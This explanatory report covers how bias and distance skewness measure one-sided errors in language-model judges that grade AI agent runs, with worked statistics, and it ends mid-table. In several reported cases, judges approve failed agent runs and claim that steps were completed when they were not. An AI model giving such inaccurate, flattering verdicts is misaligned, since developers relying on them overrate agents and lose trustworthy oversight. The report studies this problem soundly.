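# Bias and skew as measures of how reliable language-model judges of agent outcomes are

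## What does a judge of agent outcomes do, and what counts as an error?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, editing files or moving a robot arm. Each attempt leaves a record of the states the agent saw and the actions it took. This report calls that record a run, though many papers call it a "trajectory". Anyone who wants to measure how good an agent is, or to train it further, has to decide for each run whether the agent completed the task.

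Developers often give that decision to a second language model, the judge (or "verifier"), which reads the run and returns a verdict of success or failure. A judge can make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If it passes many failed runs and rejects few successful ones, the agent looks better than it is, and the judge's accuracy alone does not show this. Two statistics, bias and distance skewness, measure how one-sided a judge's errors are. Both are based on comparing the judge's verdicts with labels that are treated as correct.

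### From instruction to verdict

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an online shop. A user asks an agent to put the least expensive opaque phone case in the shopping cart. The agent receives a screenshot of the shop, chooses an action such as typing a query or clicking on a product, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it issues a stop action. In the run shown in the paper, the agent puts a case in the cart, but not the least expensive one. The judge still approves the run and produces reasons for approving it.

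A person looking through the screenshots could recognise the flaw, but it is harder to write a program that does so reliably. A script could check the cart for a specific product that the task's designer looked up in advance, but the designer would first have to decide how opaque is "opaque enough", and two cases might share the lowest price. A script could instead check the agent's steps and require it to sort the results by price, but this would reject an agent that found the right case through an advanced search.

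Looser scripts have the opposite problem of accepting too much. In one task from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on simulated websites, an agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes from a given category. It searched for the product, clicked on the first result and bought it. The benchmark's script passed the run, although the agent never checked whether the print was the cheapest.

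A model judge works from a description of success in ordinary language. The judge that Andrade and colleagues built is a multimodal model, meaning that it takes images as well as text. Its input consists of the task, every screenshot paired with the action that followed, and written criteria for three labels:

- success, if the agent did everything necessary
- partial success, if it did most of what was necessary
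- failure, if its steps were mostly incorrect.

The model generates its reasoning and then one of the labels. A rule then converts success to 1 and the other two labels to 0. The verdict is r = h(y), where y is the text that the model generates from the task, the run and the criteria, and h is the conversion rule.

The rule for converting a judge's rating into a pass or fail is a design choice that affects how many runs pass. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested one judge that rates a run from 1 to 5, with a cut-off at 4 for success. With a cut-off at 3, at least as many runs would have passed.

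A judge can still accept failed work when its prompt tells it to be impartial. The prompt in *Let's Think in Two Steps* tells the judge not to assume beforehand that the agent's work is correct or incorrect. In one run, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It compared no prices and stopped after adding an item to the cart, without checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had completed all necessary steps. In another run, the agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket, and the judge had a more detailed prompt with criteria for different types of task. The judge noted that the agent had not explicitly compared prices but still ruled the run a success because a red blanket was in the cart.

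### Where reference labels come from

A verdict is right or wrong only relative to a reference label, which comes from one of three sources.

The first is human annotation. For *AgentRewardBench*, six experts reviewed 1,302 runs from web agents built on four different models. They answered three questions about each run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions in a loop. The answer to the first question is the main standard for the judges. To measure agreement between annotators, Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label the runs of one agent on one benchmark. The two sets of labels matched on success in 89.3% of cases, which is high for work of this kind but still means that two specialists disagreed on about one run in ten.

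Software tests are the second source, and they suit coding agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real problem reports from Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already worked.

The third source is a script that reads the final state of the environment. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Scripts for WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, check the page's address and content, and for tasks that change data they also check the underlying records. Scripts for OSWorld, which covers desktop applications, inspect files, settings and databases. Researchers sometimes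 call such a script an "oracle" because it has information about the task and the environment that the judge lacks. Despite the name, scripts can be wrong too, as can tests.

Model judges are attractive because experts and scripted tests both have drawbacks. Experts are slow and expensive. Tests and scripts run quickly and give the same answer every time, but somebody has to write them for each task, and they can reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee. Lù and colleagues mention an agent that must find a listing for a certain phone and finds an equally valid listing other than the expected one. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the model judge as a way to combine the scale of automatic metrics with an expert's attention to context. A model judge can handle a new task without new code, but its answers can vary from one attempt to the next,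 and nobody knows how far to trust them without comparing them with people's judgments.

Anthropic therefore recommends deterministic checks where they are possible, model judges where they are necessary, and human graders for validation. In practice, the judge often gives a verdict on every run, and a smaller audit sample also receives reference labels. Every error rate for a judge comes from comparing its verdicts with the reference labels in such a sample.

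### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no verdict and a yes-or-no label can combine in four ways. The illustrative counts below are invented and describe an audit sample of 100 runs, of which 40 succeeded according to the reference labels.

| | Label: success | Label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: success | 38 correct passes | 24 false passes | 62 |
| Verdict: failure | 2 false fails | 36 correct fails | 38 |
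| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A false pass, or false positive, is a run that the judge passes but whose reference label is failure. "Positive" here means a verdict of success, not the detection of a fault. A false fail, or false negative, is a run that the judge fails but whose reference label is success. The usual rates are calculated from the counts of false passes, false fails, correct passes and correct fails.

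| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of successful runs that the judge passes | 38 / 40 | 95% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of successful runs that the judge fails | 2 / 40 | 5% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of failed runs that the judge fails | 36 / 60 | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of failed runs that the judge passes | 24 / 60 | 40% |
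| Success rate (s) | Share of all runs that the labels count as successes | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Judged rate | Share of all runs that the judge passes | 62 / 100 | 62% |
| Accuracy | Share of all runs where verdict and label match | (38 + 36) / 100 | 74% |
| Precision | Share of passed runs that the labels count as successes | 38 / 62 | 61% |

TPR and FNR use only the successful runs and add up to 100%. TNR and FPR use only the failed runs and also add up to 100%. Many papers call TPR "recall". Recall doesn't measure how a judge handles failed runs, so a judge that passed every run without reading it would have a recall of 100% and a TNR of 0%.

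The last three rates in the table mix the two groups of runs, so they depend on the success rate as well as on the judge:

- accuracy = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR
- judged rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR
- precision = s × TPR / judged rate.

In the example, the judge disagrees with the labels on 26 runs, with 24 false passes and 2 false fails. The judge's pass rate is 62%, compared with 40% according to the labels. Bias is this 22-point difference, which equals the number of false passes minus the number of false fails, divided by the total number of runs.

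In these tables, an error is any disagreement with the reference label, even if the label is wrong. For example, a stricter version of the judge failed the canvas print run because nothing in it showed that the print was the cheapest or came from the right category. The script had passed the run, so the tables count the verdict as a false fail, although many people would agree with the judge. On the three-way scale, a verdict of partial success counts as 0, so it is also a false fail when the label is success.

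### What depends on a verdict

A false pass and a false fail each count as one error, but they rarely do equal harm. How much harm each does depends on the gate, meaning the decision that the judge's verdict determines. Four kinds of gate are common.

- Scores and leaderboards. The judged rate stands in for the agent's success rate. False passes raise it and false fails lower it, so the damage comes from whichever error is more frequent.
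- Release decisions. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, describe evaluation results as conditions for approving a deployment, rolling back a change or granting a system more autonomy. False passes are usually the greater danger here, because they can put an agent that fails its tasks in front of users, while false fails hold back one that works.
- Filters for training data. Developers collect many runs, keep those that the judge passes and train a model to imitate them. A false pass puts a failed run among the examples, whereas a false fail only wastes a good one. For this reason Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure of a judge.
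- Feedback to the agent. The judge can check the work when the agent wants to stop, or at intervals along the way, and send it back with comments. In a method called Reflexion, the agent instead writes notes on a finished attempt in light of the verdict and uses them on the next one. A false pass withholds the correction when the agent needs it, and a false fail costs extra steps and may lead the agent away from a correct result.

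A developer who used the invented judge above to filter training data would keep 62 runs, 24 of them failures, and lose only two good runs. If the two error counts were swapped, the judge would still make 26 errors, but the developer would keep only two failures and lose 24 good runs.

### Biases in judges that compare texts

The word "bias" already has several meanings in research on model judges. Much of that research concerns chatbots, and the judge often picks the better of two answers to the same question. El Filali and Bedar list four well-known problems, including position bias (a preference for the answer that comes first), verbosity or length bias (a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality), and self-preference bias (a tendency to rate the output of the judge's own model family more highly).

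Terms like position bias name a feature that sways the judge but shouldn't, such as the order, length or authorship of the answers. One-sided error in outcome verdicts is about the direction of the mistakes, whatever caused them. Position bias in this sense needs two candidates, and a judge of outcomes usually sees one run at a time. A judge that must pick one of two answers has little room to be too generous, because approving one means rejecting the other. The exception is a format that lets the judge declare both answers good, which Gu and colleagues describe as one of the options in use.

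Length and authorship can still affect the verdict when the judge sees a single run. A preference for long runs could add false passes among long runs and false fails among short ones, and these errors might cancel out. Self-preference would make the error rates depend on which agent produced the run, which is a particular problem for a leaderboard. Both patterns differ from general leniency and require different checks. A researcher can detect position bias without reference labels, by swapping the order of the answers and seeing whether the choice changes, but needs labels to detect one-sided error in outcome verdicts.

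Andrade and colleagues call a model judge's tendency to approve flawed agent behaviour "agreement bias", and they argue that the older biases do not account for it. Their judges saw screenshots and low-level actions but not the agent's written text. The over-approval also appeared when judge and agent came from different model families, and it persisted when the researchers reordered or reworded the scoring labels. This is good evidence that neither self-preference nor the wording of the scale is the whole explanation, though either could still contribute in a particular judge.

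## How are bias and distance skewness calculated?

Both statistics begin with the error on each run, which is the verdict minus the reference label. With success as 1 and failure as 0, the error on run i is

dᵢ = verdict − label

A false pass gives an error of +1, a false fail gives −1 and a correct verdict gives 0. In the invented audit sample of 100 runs, 24 runs have an error of +1, two have −1 and 74 have 0.

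### The two formulas

Bias is the mean of these errors, where n is the number of runs:

bias = Σdᵢ / n

For the invented sample, this gives 0.22, or 22 points, as before. The figure is positive when the judge passes more runs than are labelled as passes, and negative when it passes fewer.

Distance skewness, or dSkew, compares the errors in pairs:

dSkew = 1 − Σ|dᵢ − dⱼ| / Σ|dᵢ + dⱼ|

Both sums cover all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. |dᵢ − dⱼ| is the distance between two errors. |dᵢ + dⱼ| is the distance between one error and the mirror image of the other, because adding dⱼ is the same as subtracting −dⱼ. If the errors are symmetric around zero, their mirror images form the same set of values, so the two sums are equal and dSkew is 0. If the errors lie mostly on one side of zero, the mirror images are further away, so the second sum is larger and dSkew rises. It reaches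 1 when every run has the same non-zero error. If a judge makes no errors, both sums are zero and dSkew is set to 0 by convention.

The 100 runs in the invented sample form 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Distance between the errors | Distance to the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false passes | 576 | 0 | 2 |
| Two false fails | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A false pass and a false fail | 96 | 2 | 0 |
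| An error and a correct verdict | 3,848 | 1 | 1 |
| Two correct verdicts | 5,476 | 0 | 0 |

The first sum is 4,040 and the second is 5,008, so dSkew is 1 − 4,040 / 5,008 = 0.19. Leaving out the pairs that match a run with itself would lower dSkew to 0.18, and in other samples it can make dSkew negative.

### From a test of symmetry to agent judges

The statistic comes from *A Characteristic Measure of Asymmetry and Its Application for Testing Diagonal Symmetry* (Székely and Móri, 2001). A random quantity X is diagonally symmetric if X and −X have the same distribution. *On the Szekely-Mori Asymmetry Criterion Statistics for Binary Vectors with Independent Components* (Menshenin and Zubkov, 2008) restates the theorem behind the statistic. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of |X₁ + X₂| is never smaller than the average of |X₁ − X₂|, and the two are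 equal only if the distribution is symmetric.

This theorem follows from a more general result about energy distance, which *Energy statistics* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) defines for any two distributions. Energy distance is twice the average distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other, minus the average distance between two draws from the first, minus the average distance between two draws from the second. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When the second distribution is the mirror image of the first, energy distance becomes twice the average of |X₁ + X₂| minus twice the average of |X₁ − X₂|. Dividing this by twice the average of |X₁ + X₂| gives dSkew, which therefore measures how far a set of errors is from its mirror image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

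In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used bias and dSkew together to study language models that score their own text. In their translation experiments, a model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation, and revised the text over ten rounds. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, on a scale from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The researchers subtracted a reference score from the model's score. In one example, GPT-4 gave its second revision a 0 and a human rater gave it −11, so the error was +11.

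Bias measures whether the scores are too high on average, so it can be zero even when the errors are lopsided, with a few large errors in one direction balancing many small errors in the other. Xu and colleagues therefore added dSkew, which measures whether the errors are distributed symmetrically.

Andrade and colleagues applied the same two statistics to judges of agents. Their judges' scores and labels are all either 0 or 1, so the error on a run can only be −1, 0 or 1. All nonzero errors are therefore the same size, and a few large errors can't balance many small ones.

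### The formula for yes-or-no verdicts

When only three errors are possible, the definition of dSkew reduces to a short formula. The derivation below is not from any of these papers, but it requires only basic algebra.

Let a be the number of false passes as a share of all runs, and b the number of false fails as a share of all runs. The error rate is e = a + b, which is 1 − accuracy, and bias is a − b. For two runs drawn at random, with the same run allowed twice:

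- the chance of two errors in the same direction is a² + b², and such a pair adds 0 to the first sum and 2 to the second
- the chance of two errors in opposite directions is 2ab, and such a pair adds 2 to the first sum and 0 to the second
- the chance of one error and one correct verdict is 2e(1 − e), and such a pair adds 1 to both sums.

The average of |dᵢ − dⱼ| is therefore 4ab + 2e(1 − e), and the average of |dᵢ + dⱼ| is 2a² + 2b² + 2e(1 − e). Putting these into the definition gives

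dSkew = (2a² + 2b² − 4ab) / (2a² + 2b² + 2e(1 − e))

The top of this fraction is 2(a − b)². On the bottom, a² + b² equals e² − 2ab, which leaves 2(e − 2ab). The result is

dSkew = (a − b)² / (e − 2ab)

A reader can calculate both kinds of error from the accuracy and bias alone, since a = (e + bias) / 2 and b = (e − bias) / 2. The reader can therefore check the formula against figures that Andrade and colleagues published for their judges. Numbers in the next table are percentages or percentage points.

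| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Bias | False passes (a) | False fails (b) | dSkew from the formula | Published dSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, both benchmarks | 61 | 36 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 34.2 | 34 |
| GPT-5, both benchmarks | 81 | 8 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite, OSWorld | 55 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The paper's main comparison covers 14 judges in their ordinary form. The formula reproduces the published dSkew for nine of them and is off by one point for the other five. Rounding can explain all five differences, because the paper reports accuracy and bias as whole numbers.

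### Reading a dSkew figure

For yes-or-no verdicts, dSkew adds no information beyond accuracy and bias. A table that reports all three therefore contains only two independent measurements, and a high dSkew is not separate confirmation of a high bias.

The formula also squares the difference between false passes and false fails, so dSkew doesn't show which is more common. The table below gives invented results for five judges, each on 100 runs. The last column divides bias by the error rate.

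| False passes | False fails | Accuracy | Bias | dSkew | Bias / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 74% | +0.22 | 0.19 | +0.85 |
| 2 | 24 | 74% | −0.22 | 0.19 | −0.85 |
| 13 | 13 | 74% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 97% | +0.03 | 0.03 | +1.00 |
| 30 | 15 | 55% | +0.15 | 0.06 | +0.33 |

The judge with 24 false passes and the judge with 24 false fails have the same dSkew, although one is lenient and the other is strict. Andrade and colleagues write that positive values of both statistics indicate scores systematically higher than human scores. This is true of bias, but dSkew is also positive for a strict judge. The mistake would matter in a paper that reported only dSkew, but it does not affect their conclusion because they also report bias, which shows the direction of the error and is positive for every judge in their main comparison.

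Because dSkew does not show the direction of skew, it can also mislead researchers who track it over time. In the translation experiments of Xu and colleagues, the distribution of Gemini's errors changed from right-skewed to left-skewed as the model revised its work, so dSkew first fell and then rose. A chart of dSkew alone would look like an improvement followed by a relapse, and would not show that the skew had changed direction.

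A low dSkew can mean either that a judge's errors are balanced or that it makes few of them. When all the errors go one way, dSkew equals the error rate, so the judge with three false passes and no false fails has a dSkew of only 0.03. The judge with 30 false passes and 15 false fails has a dSkew twice as high, although its errors are much more mixed.

For yes-or-no verdicts, dSkew also never exceeds the size of the bias. For a lenient judge, e − 2ab is larger than a − b by 2b(1 − a), which cannot be negative, so the formula divides the square of the bias by a number at least as large as the bias. The two statistics are equal if all the errors go one way, and dSkew falls further below the bias as errors in the other direction appear. A judge with a bias of 0.15 and a dSkew of 0.06 passes 30 failed runs in every 100 it judges, but a reader who assumes that both statistics use the same scale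 may conclude that the problem is mild.

Dividing bias by the error rate gives a clearer measure of how one-sided the errors are. It runs from −1, when every error is a false fail, to +1, when every error is a false pass. Tahata and colleagues (2009) developed a related measure for tables that compare two ratings on the same ordered scale. Their measure also runs from −1 to +1 and ignores cases where the ratings agree. It equals 0.89 for the judge with 24 false passes and two false fails when verdicts are in the rows, labels are in the columns and failure is listed before success. Neither measure shows how often the judge is wrong, so a reader still needs the error rate.

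### What dSkew adds when scores are graded

If a judge gives scores on a scale instead of a pass or fail verdict, the short formula no longer applies, and dSkew can be above zero even when bias is zero. Suppose a judge and a human expert both score runs from 1 to 10, and a run needs a 7 to pass. The expert gives four runs a 6, and the judge passes each of them with a 7. The expert gives a fifth run a 9, and the judge fails it with a 5. The errors are +1 four times and −4 once, so bias is zero, while dSkew is 0.375.

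The asymmetry matters once somebody applies the cut-off. The judge passes four runs that the expert fails and fails one that the expert passes, so bias on the pass-or-fail scale is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. A developer who checked only the bias of the graded scores would expect the judge's pass rate to be about right.

With graded scores, dSkew can also exceed the size of the bias, which never happens with yes-or-no verdicts. Bias is in the units of the scale, so doubling every error doubles the bias but leaves dSkew unchanged. A judge that adds exactly 0.1 points to every run's score has a bias of 0.1 and a dSkew of 1, the highest possible value.

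Xu and colleagues published figures for graded scores. One graduate student had first marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each model, both before any revision and after ten rounds of revision.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | dSkew before | dSkew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |

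The three models ranked in the same order by bias and by dSkew both times, and both measures rose for every model, so dSkew would not have changed the conclusion of this comparison. It does help to describe the errors. GPT-4 and Gemini started with almost the same dSkew, although Gemini overrated its translations by about one and a half points more on average.

A yes-or-no judge can also produce graded errors if researchers apply it several times to the same agent run and average the verdicts. Suppose every run in a sample failed and the judge passes each one half the time. If researchers treat each verdict as a separate observation, half the errors are +1 and half are 0, so dSkew is 0.5. If they average the verdicts for each run first, every error is 0.5 and dSkew is 1. Bias is 0.5 either way. The definition in Xu and colleagues uses the judge's expected score, which corresponds to averaging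 first. Anyone who reports dSkew from repeated verdicts should state which method they used.

### Why ordinary skewness gives a different answer

Statistical software usually has a "skewness" function, but it does not calculate distance skewness. It averages the cubed deviations from the mean and divides by the cube of the standard deviation, which describes the shape of the distribution around its own mean. For a judge, the important point is zero, where verdict and label agree, and subtracting the mean removes the bias that the researcher wants to detect.

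The difference is clearest for a judge whose only errors are false passes. Its ordinary skewness is (1 − 2a) / √(a(1 − a)), where a is again the share of all runs that are false passes.

| False passes as a share of all runs | Bias | dSkew | Ordinary skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.41 |

For a judge that never rejects a successful run, ordinary skewness falls as the judge becomes more lenient. It is zero when the judge wrongly passes 50% of runs, as it would be for perfectly symmetric errors, and negative above that. A researcher who takes a negative value to mean a strict judge would get this one wrong, so a paper should give the formula it used and not only the word "skew".

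### How precise is a measured bias?

An audit sample contains only some of the runs that a judge might see, so another sample would give a somewhat different bias. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. The variance of the errors is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Every false pass and false fail has a square of 1, so the mean of the squares is the error rate e, and

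standard error of bias = √((e − bias²) / n)

The measured bias plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

One of the VisualWebArena judges in Andrade and colleagues had an accuracy of 65% and a bias of 26 points, so its error rate e is 0.35. With one run for each of the benchmark's 910 tasks, the standard error is √((0.35 − 0.26²) / 910) = 0.018. The interval is about 3.5 points on either side, from 22.5 to 29.5. An audit of 100 runs with the same rates would give an interval of about 10 points on either side, from 16 to 36, which is enough to establish that the judge is lenient but not to distinguish it from a judge whose bias is 20 points. An interval of 5 points on either side would take about 430 labelled runs.

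This formula uses the fact that each run has both a verdict and a label. In the invented sample of 100 runs, it gives 22 points plus or minus 9. Treating the judged rate and the success rate as if they came from two unrelated samples would give plus or minus 13.5, which is wider than necessary.

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, addresses a narrower question: could false passes and false fails be equally likely, with the difference between them due to chance? It uses only the two counts of errors:

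McNemar's statistic = (false passes − false fails)² / (false passes + false fails)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The invented sample gives (24 − 2)² / 26 = 18.6. The VisualWebArena judge made roughly 278 false passes and 41 false fails, which gives about 176. The same rates in 100 runs would give about 19. Chance is not a credible explanation for any of these results.

The threshold of 3.84 is an approximation that works poorly when there are few errors. A judge with five false passes and no false fails has a McNemar statistic of 5, which is above the threshold. The exact test treats each error as a fair coin toss. The chance that five tosses all land on the same side is 2/32, or about 6%, so the result is not quite significant at the 5% level.

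For yes-or-no verdicts, McNemar's test is the same as the test of symmetry that Székely and Móri proposed. Their statistic, as Menshenin and Zubkov give it, adds up |dᵢ + dⱼ| − |dᵢ − dⱼ| over all pairs of different runs and divides by the sum of |dᵢ|. A pair adds 2 to the first sum if both verdicts are wrong in the same direction, −2 if they are wrong in opposite directions, and 0 if either is correct. The quotient equals McNemar's statistic minus 1. Székely and Móri's test adds the 1 back and compares the result with the same threshold of 3.84.

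The test is more conservative for graded scores. Menshenin and Zubkov note that the threshold gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5% in large samples when the errors take two opposite values with equal probability. For other symmetric distributions, 5% is an upper limit, so the test may miss some real asymmetry. *Empirical Likelihood Test for Diagonal Symmetry* (2019) proposes an alternative that is also based on energy distance and takes its threshold from a standard chi-square distribution.

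A statistically significant bias can be small. If a judge made 550 false passes and 450 false fails in 10,000 runs, McNemar's statistic would be 10, well above the threshold, but the bias would be only one percentage point. Small samples tend to inflate dSkew because it can't be negative, so any chance difference between the two error counts pushes it above zero. For a judge with an error rate of 30% and no real tendency toward false passes or false fails, dSkew would average about 0.01 in samples of 100 runs and about 0.06 in samples of 20.

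### When several runs share a task

The standard error and McNemar's test both assume the runs are independent. Audit samples often break this assumption, because developers give the same task to several agents or let one agent attempt it several times. If a task is worded so that the judge overlooks a requirement, the judge is likely to overlook it in every run. Five false passes on one task then provide less evidence than five on different tasks.

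If every task has the same number of runs, a researcher can correct for this by averaging the errors within each task and treating each average as a single observation. The bias stays the same, but its standard error becomes the standard deviation of the task averages divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

The interval widens more when the errors within a task are more similar. If each task has m runs and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 910 runs in the earlier calculation had come from 182 tasks with five runs each. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple and the interval would widen from 3.5 points on either side to 6. If the judge made the same error on every run of a task, the sample would give only as much information as 182 independent runs, and the interval would be 7.7 points on either side.

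Repeated verdicts on one run raise the same issue. Andrade and colleagues collected 7,280 verdicts on VisualWebArena, eight for each of the 910 tasks, to study how consistent a judge is. These show how much a judge's verdicts vary on the same run, but they are not 7,280 independent runs. Using that number in the formula would make the interval misleadingly narrow, at 1.2 points on either side.

If some tasks have more runs than others, the researcher also has to choose whether to weight runs or tasks equally. Weighting runs equally gives tasks with many runs more influence, so the two choices can give different values for bias. The researcher can get an interval for either value by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs.

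McNemar's test needs a similar change because it treats each error as a separate coin toss. The researcher can instead toss one coin per task and reverse the sign of all that task's errors if it lands on tails. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a bias as large as the measured one would arise if neither direction were favoured. For yes-or-no verdicts, dSkew can still be calculated from the two error shares, but the 3.84 threshold no longer applies.

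## Why can accuracy hide one-sided errors, and can bias hide them too?

Researchers who check a judge against human labels usually report how often the two match, which is called raw agreement or accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that the best-known benchmarks for model judges use it as their headline figure. But two judges with opposite faults can have the same accuracy. Some of the measures researchers recommend instead have the same weakness.

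### Three judges with the same accuracy

Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeeded, and three invented judges each make 20 errors. Judge A makes 20 false passes, judge B makes 20 false fails, and judge C makes ten of each. Three other measures often appear beside accuracy or instead of it:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR.
- The Youden index, or J, is TPR + TNR − 1, which is the same as TPR − FPR. It is 0 for a judge that passes failed runs as readily as successful ones, and 1 for a judge that makes no errors.
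- Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement between verdicts and labels exceeds what chance would produce.

The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of matches expected if the judge assigned the same number of passes at random. Judge A passes 70 of the 100 runs. If it picked them at random, on average 35 of the 70 would be successes and 15 of the other 30 would be failures, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

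| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passes / false fails | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| TPR / TNR | 100% / 60% | 60% / 100% | 80% / 80% | Yes, as a pair |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| Youden index | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| Judged rate | 70% | 30% | 50% | Only beside the success rate |
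| Bias | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Yes |
| dSkew | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | No |

An agent that succeeds half the time would get a score of 70%, 30% or 50%, depending on the judge. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, J and kappa don't show this difference. They also don't confirm one another, because all four rows contain the same information. When exactly half the runs succeed, balanced accuracy equals accuracy, and J and kappa both equal 2 × accuracy − 1.

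*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) contains a real example of a judge that is too strict. Human reviewers labelled 100 runs of an agent that operates graphical interfaces and counted 29 successes. The judge agreed with them on 94 runs, with a kappa of 0.84, which by convention counts as almost perfect agreement. All six errors were false fails. The judge passed 23 runs, so its bias was −6 points, and it rejected about one successful run in five. If both kinds of error were equally likely, six errors would all be of the same kind only about 3% of the time.

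Judge C, by contrast, has zero bias and zero dSkew but is wrong about one run in five. Its success rate is correct because its errors in the two directions cancel in the total, but a developer who used its verdicts to filter training data would keep 50 runs, ten of them failures. Even a judge that passed half the runs at random would have a bias of about zero on this sample. It would make roughly 25 errors of each kind, and its J and kappa would also be about zero. A bias near zero is therefore a good sign only when the error rate is also low.

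### The same judge on weak and strong agents

Accuracy and bias also depend on how often the agent succeeds. Accuracy does because it weights TPR and TNR by the shares of successful and failed runs. Subtracting the success rate, s, from the judged rate gives a similar formula for bias:

bias = (1 − s) × FPR − s × FNR

As an agent improves, the judge has fewer chances to make false passes and more chances to make false fails.

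One of the VisualWebArena judges that Andrade and colleagues tested had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 47%. The next table shows the results if the judge kept those rates for agents of different ability.

| Success rate | Judged rate | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 56% | +40 points |
| 47% | 70% | 67% | +23 points |
| 84% | 84% | 83% | 0 |
| 90% | 86% | 86% | −4 points |

The judge looks very lenient on the weakest agent and slightly strict on the strongest, although its TPR and TNR never change. (The 47% row uses the success rate that Andrade and colleagues state for their agent. They published a bias of 26 points for this judge, which would fit a success rate of about 43%.)

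Bias is zero when the success rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 0.53 / 0.63, or 84%, for this judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues likewise show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) that a judge with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10% overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. This crossing point is a poor guide to the judge's quality. At a success rate of 84%, the VisualWebArena judge would still pass more than half of the failed runs, but so few runs would fail that false passes and false fails would be equal in number, making both bias and dSkew zero.

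The table uses the same TPR and TNR for every agent, but in practice they may differ. Andrade and colleagues report that over-approval is worse on runs from stronger agents. If FPR rises as agents improve, bias will fall more slowly than in the table, but it will still become small. At a success rate of 90%, a judge that rejected 10% of successful runs and passed every failed run would have a bias of one percentage point.

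The agent's success rate can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. The same judge caught 63% of the failures on OSWorld and only 47% on VisualWebArena, yet its bias was slightly worse on OSWorld, at 28 points compared with 26. The OSWorld agent succeeded on only 22% of its tasks, which left many more failed runs for the judge to pass by mistake.

The choice of audit sample can have a similar effect. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators reviewed 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, spread evenly over 16 applications. Five of the accepted runs were not full successes, and 25 of the rejected runs were full successes. Bias in this sample is −2.1 points. If the judge accepted 20% of runs in ordinary use, the same error rates among accepted and rejected runs would give a bias of −4.0 points. *CUA-Universe* therefore reweights the sample by the judge's true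 acceptance rate for each application before reporting agreement of 97.0% and a kappa of 0.94. Its "false-negative rate" of 5.2% is the share of rejected runs that were successful, whereas the FNR used here is the share of successful runs that were rejected. Calculating that FNR from this sample requires the acceptance rate.

### When most outputs are good

Accuracy is especially misleading when one of the two labels is rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each item of feedback was valid. The models judged feedback, not agent runs, so their error rates may not carry over to judges of agents, but a rare label affects the accuracy calculation in the same way.

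Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid items but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, caught the largest share of invalid items (TNR 53.5%) but approved the smallest share of valid ones (TPR 83.8%). The table compares it with a judge that has a TPR of exactly 96% and a TNR of exactly 25%, and with one that approves everything. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's TPR and TNR are published, and the last four columns are calculated from the rates and the 7.5% share.

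| Judge | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Bias | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
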